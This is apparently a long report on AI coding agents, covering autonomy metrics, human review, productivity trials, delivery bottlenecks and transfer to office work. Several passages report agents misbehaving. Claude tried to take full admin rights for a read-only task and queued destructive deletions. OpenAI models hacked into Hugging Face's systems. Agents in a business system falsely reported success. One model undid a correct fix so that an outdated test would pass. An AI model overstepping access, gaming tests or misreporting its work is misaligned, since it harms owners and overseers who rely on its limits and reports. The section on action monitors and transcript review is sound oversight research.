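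While working, the agent may find that two customers have usernames that differ only in capital letters. A short answer from someone can settle whether the new form should allow this, but if nobody is available, the agent has to guess or stop. According to a summary of Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* on the online wiki jc-aiwiki, Claude asks for clarification on complex tasks more than twice as often as people interrupt it. This shows that Claude notices some gaps in its instructions, but not whether it asks about the right ones. The experiment in *Knowing When to Stop* is stronger evidence that asking helps, although it did not test vague requests.

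People can also step in without being asked. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns (the work Claude does after one prompt) instead of 5%. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The differences may also arise because people who dislike working this way are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

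Claude Code's longest turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026. Working time at the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. This growth was in a small number of unusual turns. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, points out that the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds.

It is easy to read such figures as a measure of ability, but several other things can lengthen a run:

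- Users may trust the agent more and give it larger tasks. A copy of the study's findings at CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* notes that run length rose smoothly and didn't jump when new models came out. Anthropic infers that existing models could already work more independently than users let them. However, users may also switch to new models gradually, which would smooth out a jump.
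- The product may interrupt less. Anthropic says that auto mode allows longer stretches of work, so run times from before and after August 2026 are not directly comparable.
- The model may simply be slow, as Claude Opus 5 was next to GPT-5.6 Sol in Vals AI's tests.

Run length also cannot be compared directly with METR's time horizons. According to the study, as quoted on the blog Ftrain, METR's tests involve no human interaction and no real consequences. In actual use, Claude pauses for feedback and users interrupt it.

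Intervention counts are more informative when combined with results. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). Greater trust alone would not explain the higher success rate, but staff learning to give better instructions could.

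The later study found that a typical session had about four turns, with around ten actions per prompt. Claude took about eight actions when the user made most of the execution decisions, and about sixteen when Claude made most of the planning decisions. These figures cover only interactive sessions, and a substantial share of Claude Code's activity involves no person.

### Review and responsibility

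When the username feature is finished, someone has to decide whether to release it. A reviewer who knows the business might ask what happens to old usernames, even if the specification doesn't mention them. If no one reviews the change, the company may first learn of the problem from a customer whose messages went to a stranger.

Lopopolo's team delegated most reviewing to agents. Codex reviews its own changes, asks other agents for comments and revises the code until those agents approve it. People may review a change but don't have to. The agents also copied poor patterns already in the code, and for a time the team spent every Friday cleaning up the resulting code. Later, the engineers wrote their preferences as rules and had agents search for violations. A person can review most of the corrections in under a minute.

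Lopopolo defends the light review by arguing that mistakes are easy to correct when agents produce changes so quickly, and that waiting for review holds up a lot of work. That may be true of an internal product whose users can report a fault to the team that built it. The booking company can fix its code just as quickly, but it cannot take back messages that a stranger has already read. The amount of review should therefore depend on how reversible the damage is as well as how fast the agent can repair the code.

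The company also remains responsible when agents write and review all the code. Customers can demand an explanation or compensation for a feature only from the people who chose to release it.

### How much of the laboratories' work agents lead

AI companies use agents more heavily than most companies do and have begun to publish figures on what their staff still do. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to its codebase in September 2026 (Rai, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*). Its engineers now spend more time directing and reviewing that work.

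Writing the code is different from leading the work, though. Anthropic also rates its AI research and development on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes. The main levels are:

- **AL0:** AI is not involved.
- **AL3 ("collaborates"):** AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- **AL4 ("leads"):** AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
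- **AL5:** AI finds the problem, works out what to do, and develops, tests and deploys the solution without human involvement.

In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was rated AL3 or above, including the share Claude led, so people closely directed the agent in roughly two-thirds of the work. None reached AL5. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages, which may not fully show who made each decision.

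METR provided a partial outside check by reviewing Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff between August and October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff said that research advances mainly through AI assistance, with few fully autonomous contributions. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Research can therefore speed up a great deal while people still direct most of it. But Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

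In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A success in actual use therefore often includes some human work, whereas a success on SWE-bench includes none after the task begins. The figure doesn't show how much labour the agents saved, because it counts a brief correction the same as an afternoon of steering.

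High-level planning made up very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produced. The amount of text is a crude measure of planning, because deciding to abandon a project takes far fewer words than writing its code. But OpenAI also says that people set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

### Authority is separate from ability

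An agent may know how to do something and have the necessary access without having permission to do it. If the booking company's agent holds the password to the live database, it could rename a few real customers to test its code. The test might work, even though nobody had agreed to it. Using a better model or describing the feature more clearly would not by itself establish what the agent is allowed to do.

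Anthropic gives examples of actions by Claude that auto mode stopped at the company's own offices. In one session, Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to assign a role with full administrative control. In another, it queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Both times, the agent was working on a legitimate task but went beyond what the task required.

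Other agents took unauthorized actions on real systems in 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI temporarily shut down the service its agents used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions and more monitoring. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In September, OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models and promised regular reports, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

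These incidents show that it is risky to decide how much access an agent should have based on its success rate. A more capable agent can do more with the same password, including things its owner never thought to forbid. The safest limits are those the environment enforces, such as restricting the agent to a test database with no real customer data.

### Which supports have been automated

Agents now make most execution decisions, and classifiers approve many of the individual commands that people used to approve. Agents also write tests and do first reviews, but those tests and reviews still depend on an outside standard of what is correct.

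Other human work now happens earlier. An engineer who used to correct the same fault in every review can write a linter once, and a team that used to explain its design to each newcomer can document it in the repository. A note on software developer Martin Fowler's website, also called *Harness Engineering*, argues that such systems can capture only part of a developer's experience and should direct human effort to where it matters most rather than try to eliminate it.

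People now do some of their supervision after agents have acted, and much more selectively. About 30,000 agents were active on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and a monitor checked every action before it ran. It blocked one in 47,000 actions, more than 20,000 over the month. According to Mint, a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. They can investigate those cases closely, but they depend on the automated systems to find the right ones.

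People still choose the goal, decide what counts as done when no existing program or test can settle it, grant authority, and answer for the result. An agent can draft the booking company's policy on old usernames, but someone at the company has to accept the policy and its consequences for customers.

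## What agent-written code is worth in use

Suppose the booking company's agent has finished the username feature and every test passes. Customers still gain nothing until a colleague reviews the code, someone merges and releases it, and people find and use the new form. Researchers have measured agents' work at each of these stages, and a large gain at one stage is often much smaller at the next.

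| Stage | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Whether the code does what the tests require | Readability, documentation, and behaviour the tests miss |
| Review | Whether a maintainer finds the code acceptable | Problems the reviewer overlooks |
| Merge | Whether the code entered the project | Whether anyone examined it closely |
| Release | Whether the developers published a new version | Whether anyone installs it |
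| Use | Whether people download, rate or rely on it | How much they benefit |

### Maintainers would reject about half of the passing patches

In March 2026, METR published a study of whether agent-written code that passes a benchmark's tests would also pass review by a project's maintainers. Four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) judged 296 pull requests that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an agent had written each pull request.

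Maintainers disagree with one another, and a strict one may reject good work. To allow for this, METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. An agent with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the agents scored 24 percentage points lower in the maintainers' reviews than on the tests.

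Some rejected patches did not fix the reported problem, which shows that the tests had gaps. Others broke another part of the project. A third group worked but had poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. A programmer can often tidy up a clumsy patch in minutes but may have to start again on one that misses the bug.

The comparison favors the human fixes. A merged fix has usually been through review and revision, as the username fix had, while each agent made one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't meet the standard, and expects better instructions to solve many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automatic checks. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figure of one half applies to the agents of 2025 and may be too pessimistic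 for current ones.

An earlier METR study, from August 2025, estimated how much work such patches still need. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of them. METR's researchers then read 15 of the patches and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish a patch that had passed, while the original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each task. A patch that isn't ready to merge can therefore still save time, although the estimate rests on four patches and leaves out the time spent instructing the agent and reading its code.

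### What trials of working time found

A randomized trial can measure the saving more directly. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Davison reports in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster. Most had used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the measured slowdown is out of date, but the misjudgement is still a reason to distrust developers' own estimates of time saved.

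METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero. But METR considers the data unreliable, for reasons that Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others.

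Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they had not submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Leaving out those tasks can hide most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has one task that takes 10 hours with or without AI, and another that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI cuts the total from 30 hours to 12, but if she submits only the first task, the experiment finds no saving.

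Measuring the time became harder too, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than its estimates, but it cannot tell from its data how much larger.

TFD (2026), an outside analyst, looked for signs of this in the published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. TFD found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour. Assuming that half of the data was missing and that AI helped more in the missing half, TFD estimated a speed-up of about 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a large effect, so the estimate is a rough indication of how large an effect selection could hide.

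METR has since piloted one of the alternative designs it had proposed, in which everyone works on the same task. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Fixing the task stops participants from choosing work that suits them. However, the pilot compares two models, so it cannot replace the estimate of how much time AI saves over working without it. A program's running time is also easier to measure than the quality of most software.

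### Twice as many pull requests at one company

Company records can cover far more work than a trial, but the developers choose when to use AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a medium-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. The data covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

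Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. That increase also reflects everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same that month. Their main estimate is that AI, at April 2026 levels of use, raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. The size of the effect is uncertain, because two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, give average effects of adoption of 14% and 18%, compared with 42% in the basic model. Neither result is statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues argue that these methods attribute too much of the growth in early 2026 to general changes over time rather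 than to AI.

Developers do not seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target based on pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Routine maintenance did not account for the increase in output either, as features and bug fixes grew at least as fast. The gain was concentrated in newer repositories, where adoption raised output by 44%. In repositories created before 2022, the estimated gain was 12% and could be due to chance.

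He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but such measures don't capture unnoticed faults or code that will be hard to change later. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and set no limit on spending. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7 times.

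### Reviewers cannot keep up

The same company shows what happened to review. The number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company filled the gap mostly with AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
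| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Code review changed so much between 2024 and 2026 that a stable merge rate is weak evidence of stable quality. In the records, a merge after a silent approval looks the same as one after a careful review.

Review was light in many open-source projects too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than human ones, yet those from all five were merged faster. The faster merges may reflect smaller and better-defined changes, so merge speed is a poor measure of quality.

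*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed pull requests with traces of AI less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap vanished after weighting by contributor, so a few very productive contributors probably caused it. Human comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request, including those with no trace of AI, which suggests that reviewers were paying less attention to code in general.

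In a GitLab survey, 85% of 1,528 software professionals agreed that AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it, according to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*. GitLab sells tools for those later stages, so it has an interest in the finding, but the company records are consistent with it.

### Many more commits, few more users

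*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers through to published software. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer who never did, using the non-adopter's records from exactly one year earlier. The earlier records matter because many developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

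The table gives the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code on a developer's own computer, work while the developer supervises.

| Measure | Autocomplete (2022) | Interactive agents (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Repositories worked on | 14% | 26% |
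| Releases | 10% | 20% |

The paper's best-known finding is that AI raised commits by 180% but releases by only 30%. Each total is the sum of separate estimates for successive tools. The estimates for commits are 36% for autocomplete, 109% for interactive agents and 34% for agents that work unsupervised. The autocomplete estimate comes from people who adopted GitHub Copilot in 2022 and the other two from people who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group of developers was observed to increase its commits by 180%.

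The figures are also averages of each developer's percentage change, so someone who rarely codes counts as much as a full-time professional. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers, who had averaged 0.4 a week, and by 62% among the most active quarter, who had averaged about 21. Total commits must therefore have risen by less than 109%.

Developers may also adopt a new tool just as they begin a busy period. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, and found a lasting 23% increase in commits. Even if busier periods caused all of that increase, most of the increase with agents would remain. The estimate for releases is less certain because it includes only developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tool, which leaves out anyone who published for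 the first time with an agent's help.

The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from 30,000–50,000 in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Releases of new Chrome extensions more than doubled between 2023 and mid-2026, and releases of new Android apps recovered from a long decline. But the total number of ratings or downloads that each month's new releases received in their first three months did not rise in any of the three stores.

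Demirer and colleagues also report that the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. They conclude that users gained little from the extra apps, even in their choice of niche products. That conclusion may be too strong. The share of apps with at least ten ratings fell by a third, from 21% to 14%, but the number of new apps grew so much that the number reaching ten ratings may not have fallen. The data also don't show whether the extra apps were poor or people never found them.

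App store data also leave out software that organizations build for themselves. Malo and colleagues cite a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey in which 32% of respondents said their organization had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. Such tools may be valuable without a public release or any downloads. However, the survey answers do not show how much money the organizations saved or whether the tools worked reliably, and purchased software's share of US investment grew over the same period.

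### How the other stages absorb a gain

A simple calculation shows why faster coding has a limited effect on delivery. Suppose the username feature takes the booking company ten working days: one to specify, three to code, three to review, and three to integrate, test and release. An agent makes the coding five times as fast, so it takes 0.6 days instead of three. The whole feature now takes 7.6 days, which makes delivery only 1.32 times as fast. In general, if coding takes up a share s of the total time and becomes k times as fast, then

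speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k).

Even if the agent wrote the code instantly, the feature would still take seven days, a speed-up of 1/(1 − 0.3), or 1.43. The other stages may also get slower. If reviewers have so many changes to read that review takes 5.4 days instead of three, the feature takes ten days again. Having more changes in progress can also cause more conflicts between them, which lengthens integration.

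The company may still deliver more features per month, because a developer can start the next one while the first waits for review. A study by He and colleagues found that output per developer rose even though AI-written pull requests took about 22% longer from first commit to merge or closure than the same developer's other pull requests that month, after accounting for size. The higher output can continue only while reviewers, or the automated systems that replace them, keep up with the pull requests.

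Demirer and colleagues built a similar idea into a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with fresh human effort. If output at one stage grows by a factor G while the human effort at the next stays the same, output at the next stage grows by

G_next = (0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

They chose the two underlying parameters to fit the results for autocomplete. Starting from the 228% increase in lines (G = 3.28), the formula gives increases of 55%, 30%, 19%, 13% and 9% at the next five stages. The measured increases were 51%, 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%. With an unlimited supply of code, G⁻³ becomes zero, and output at the next stage can rise to at most 0.25^(−1/3), or 1.59, times its original level. The model shows how a large increase in code can become a small increase in releases, though a fit to five numbers doesn't prove that software production works this way.

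The same model underpredicts the effect of interactive agents on files, commits and pull requests. Demirer and colleagues think this is because agents also help with those later stages, whereas autocomplete only helps write lines. If agents take over more of the reviewing and testing, a larger part of the gain could reach users. The value of that gain would still depend on demand, since delivering a feature in seven days instead of ten is worth very little if few customers want it.

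### What the share of AI-written code leaves out

Google and Anthropic publish the share of their code that AI writes, and Anthropic's had passed 90% by September 2026. These figures show that programmers have changed how they work, but they don't measure how independently the AI worked or what the code was worth.

The share of code that an agent wrote doesn't measure how much a developer directed the work. Code can be 90% AI-written whether the developer specified every function, checked every line and sent the agent back five times, or typed a single sentence and left the agent unsupervised. The study of Claude Code sessions showed that people can leave most of the typing to an agent while still making most of the planning decisions.

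The share of code written by AI can also rise without any gain in useful output. Suppose a team writes 1,000 lines a month by hand, and an agent adds 9,000. AI writes 90% of the code, whether the added lines run a feature that thousands of customers use or repeat functions the project already had. Agents also tend to write more lines than people do for the same task, which raises their share further.

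Results also depend on what the company counts and how it identifies AI's contribution. Demirer and colleagues found Claude Code's signature on just over 5% of public GitHub commits in early 2026, but developers often commit an agent's work under their own names. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of its study period. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written. These figures have different populations and definitions, so they cannot be ranked against one another or against Anthropic's.

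He and colleagues also measured output at the last company, which provides a useful check on what a 90% share might mean. If AI wrote 90% of the code and people wrote as much as before, total output would be ten times as high. The study's main estimate was 1.46 times, based on the number of pull requests, regardless of their value.

Anthropic's own figures allow a similar comparison. METR estimates that the pace of improvement on well-defined tasks has doubled, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. The booking company could better judge the worth of its new feature by counting how many customers change their usernames without contacting support.

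## How far skill at code carries over to other work

Most work produces something other than a patch. Suppose a storm closes one of the venues on the booking company's website, and someone has to rebook or refund forty customers. The agent that built the username feature could probably query the database for the affected bookings in seconds. But it would also have to decide who can move to another date and who should get a refund, and explain the decision to each customer. Whether skill at code helps with those tasks is a question of transfer, which is improvement in one kind of work that results from training or skill in another.

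### Why coding skill might carry over

Office work takes place largely in software, and an agent that can write programs can operate most software. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) contrasts such an agent with a banking agent that has four tools, one for reading a balance and three for moving money. The banking agent can do nothing else, whereas a coding agent can write whatever tool it needs and use error messages to fix it. People already use coding agents to prepare taxes and organize personal notes.

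Ivanov and colleagues also cite two older experiments. In one, adding code to the pretraining data improved results on natural-language reasoning tests by up to 8.2% (relative). In the other, an agent that acted by running Python scripts had a 20% higher success rate on non-coding tasks than agents that wrote tool calls in a fixed format. Neither experiment tested whether practice at fixing bugs makes an agent better at handling bookings.

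Many of the steps are also the same. An agent fixing the username bug searches for the right file, plans and tries a change, reads the result and corrects its mistake. An agent rebooking customers searches the records, tries an arrangement, finds that it leaves two people without a room, and tries again. Surge AI, which sells training data, compares this to a junior engineer who gets better at reviewing code after a year of planning weddings, because the work taught them to track how one change affects everything else.

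### What other work often lacks

The username bug was unusually easy to work on, and not only because the fix was small:

| | Username bug | Rebooking forty customers |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reject names that end in a line break | Treat customers fairly at a reasonable cost |
| Information | Text in the repository | Partly in phone calls and people's memories |
| Mistakes | Git restores the old code | Nobody can unsend an email |
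| Feedback | Tests give a result in minutes | A customer may complain weeks later, or never come back |

Missing information may be the hardest of these to overcome with a better model. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* (2025) asks why people still write their own emails when models can produce a reasonable one faster than anyone can type. The author went through some emails from the previous year. Answering one about a possible job required knowing whether the author wanted the job and when they were free, and answering another required knowing what two people had said in an earlier conversation. Giving a model access to a calendar is easy, but recording people's conversations raises privacy and security problems that better coding skills can't solve.

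However, some tasks outside software are easier to check than some within it. Matching invoices to payments has an exact answer that a program can check, unlike designing the structure of a new program. If checkable goals and quick feedback are what matter, a coding agent should do well at matching invoices and may struggle with program design.

### A coding agent with a browser

In *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers*, Soni, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the gap comes from missing tools. They started with OpenHands, which could already run code and read web pages as text. Their version, OpenHands-Versa, adds screenshots with labeled boxes around buttons and links, a web search service, and a tool that converts PDFs, slides and other files to text. Every ten steps, the model gets a fixed prompt to summarize its progress and plan its next steps.

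They ran both agents with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three benchmarks. GAIA consists of questions that require web research and work with files. The Agent Company is a simulated software firm where the agent manages projects, analyses finances and chats with simulated coworkers. SWE-bench Multimodal has bugs in JavaScript projects, often with pictures of the problem. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in full:

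| Benchmark | OpenHands | OpenHands-Versa |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 37.2 | 51.2 |
| The Agent Company | 26.3 | 30.9 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 31.7 | 31.3 |

Even without the new tools, the coding agent did about as well on GAIA as Magentic-One, a team of agents designed for general assistance, which scored 37.9% with older OpenAI models. The new tools raised the coding agent's GAIA score by 14 points and left its coding score almost unchanged, so many of its failures at web research were due to poor tools. On GAIA's validation questions, its score ranged from 57.0% to 64.2% depending on which of three search services it used.

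Better tools helped less at the simulated company, where the agent still failed about seven tasks in ten. In one task, it had to find a drinks survey on a file-sharing site and send the three most popular choices to the HR manager. It got stuck in a loop and never found the file. In a second task, it had to copy a list of open issues from one system to another, but it stopped after copying only some of them. Coding agents stop early on long software projects too.

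In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Soni and colleagues conclude that specialist agents for these kinds of work offer no practical benefit. Their evidence does not support so broad a conclusion, because they compared OpenHands-Versa only with systems whose code others could run, and most of those used older models. At the time, undocumented systems on the GAIA leaderboard had scored as high as 77%.

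### A coding agent in a business system

Ivanov and colleagues gave a coding agent work where the code was only a means to an end. They set up a fictional company in Odoo, an open-source program that businesses use to manage sales, stock, purchasing and staff. The agent had a command line, a database login and brief examples of five types of record, and had to work out the rest of the system itself.

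In one scenario, a customer needs 40 office chairs within 7 days for at most $12,000, and another customer needs 30 within 10 days for at most $9,000. The agent has to fill both orders from stock, manufacturing or purchases. It must keep a gross margin of at least 25% and spend as little as possible on procurement, without changing the list price. A verifier then checks the final database against a rubric that covers whether the agent met the constraints, found the cheapest plan, linked the records correctly and followed company policy.

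On ten easy scenarios, such as creating an order or choosing the cheapest vendor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably scored above 80%. This score is measured against a rubric, so it can't be compared with the percentages of fully completed tasks at The Agent Company. Performance broke down when a scenario required five or more decisions under five or more constraints. As the scenarios got harder, the agent's plans were at first workable but too expensive, and on the hardest ones they violated the constraints. GPT-5's business plans were as good or better, but it made more mistakes in its calls to Odoo and scored lower overall.

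Several failures happened where the agent had to turn a business rule into code, or a query result into a business decision:

- The policy allowed purchases only from American vendors. Each vendor's record included a country code, but the agent selected vendors whose names contained words such as "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst".
- The agent had to scrap circuit boards damaged by condensation. It assumed that damp boards must be in a fridge, searched for a storage location of that name, found none, and concluded that someone had already thrown the boards away.
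- A policy required employees' days off to be consecutive. The agent scheduled separate days and reported success.

The agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was right or wrong. Ivanov and colleagues attribute this to uneven feedback from Odoo, which returned an error when the agent misspelled a field but accepted an order from the wrong vendor. They also suggest that training on code teaches a model to treat a script that runs as a finished job. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and agents also falsely claim success in ordinary software work.

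The study is small, with 20 scenarios and two models from 2025, and was written by employees of a company that builds agents. It has no software tasks with the same number of constraints for comparison. People would have struggled with some of the harder scenarios without a computer, so the decline may reflect difficult calculations more than anything particular to business. The vendor mistake is better evidence of a gap between domains because avoiding it required no difficult calculation. In a well-tested codebase, a filter on the wrong field would probably have failed a test.

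### What training on bug fixes does to other coding skills

Tests of finished agents cannot show where a skill came from. A more direct method is to train a model on one kind of work and measure how its performance on another changes.

Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, did this within software. They took seven public models that other teams had trained on records of agents fixing bugs. Then they tested each one, and the model it started from, on three tasks taken from Django, the source of almost half of SWE-bench Verified. The model had to write the body of a method (a function that belongs to a class) from its description, complete a half-written method, or repair a broken one. They also used LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming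 puzzles. The table shows the change from the starting model in percentage points:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Write | Complete | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
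| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Every model gained at least 13 points on SWE-bench Verified, but scores fell in 18 of the 28 other comparisons. Some changes are tiny. Each Django test has 359 methods, so a change of 2.5 points is only nine methods. The two models with the largest drops sometimes failed to follow the instructions at all. Even so, six of the seven models got worse at repairing a method in Django, despite so much practice at fixing bugs in Python projects.

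The pattern was similar when Shibaev and colleagues trained two models on the Django tasks themselves, one task at a time. In all six cases, the models improved on the task they were trained on, by 5 to 23 points. On the other tasks and LiveCodeBench, they got worse in 13 of 18 comparisons.

However, these tests allowed the model only one reply and no tools, so an agent trained to reproduce a bug, edit the code and run tests could do none of those things. The results are therefore strong evidence that a higher SWE-bench score need not mean better coding in general, but weak evidence about whether training on bug fixes would help an agent with office work, where it could still search for information and check its results.

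### What training on office work does to coding

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, went in the opposite direction. They trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model, on 363 office tasks in 27 categories, including spreadsheets, calendars, documents and web research. A successful rollout typically took 30 to 40 turns. The model first learned to reproduce 3,000 good rollouts by a different model, Kimi K2.6, and then practised the same tasks with reinforcement learning. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model's coding scores rose along with the rest:

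| Benchmark | Type of work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks | Office work like that in training | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks with many tools | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4 | Choosing and calling functions | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Changes to software projects | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line tasks | 44.9% | 47.7% |

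The gain on SWE-bench Pro comes to about 42 of 731 tasks, too many to attribute to luck on individual tasks. After training, the model also ran a standard test program in 73% of its attempts, up from 38%, and its patches added an average of 112 lines, down from 416. It searched about as much as before but reread material less often.

Mehta and colleagues found that training changed how the model handled office tasks and code in similar ways. In one coding task, a parser had to preserve certain control characters. The untrained model did this correctly, then found an old test that expected the previous behaviour and undid its work to make the test pass. The trained model recognized that the test was out of date. In an office task, the untrained model noted that every course in a timetable had to be at second-year level, but chose a first-year course while fixing an overloaded semester. The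 trained model kept to the rule. These examples come from tasks that the model failed before training and passed afterwards, so they illustrate the improvement but don't show how often it occurred.

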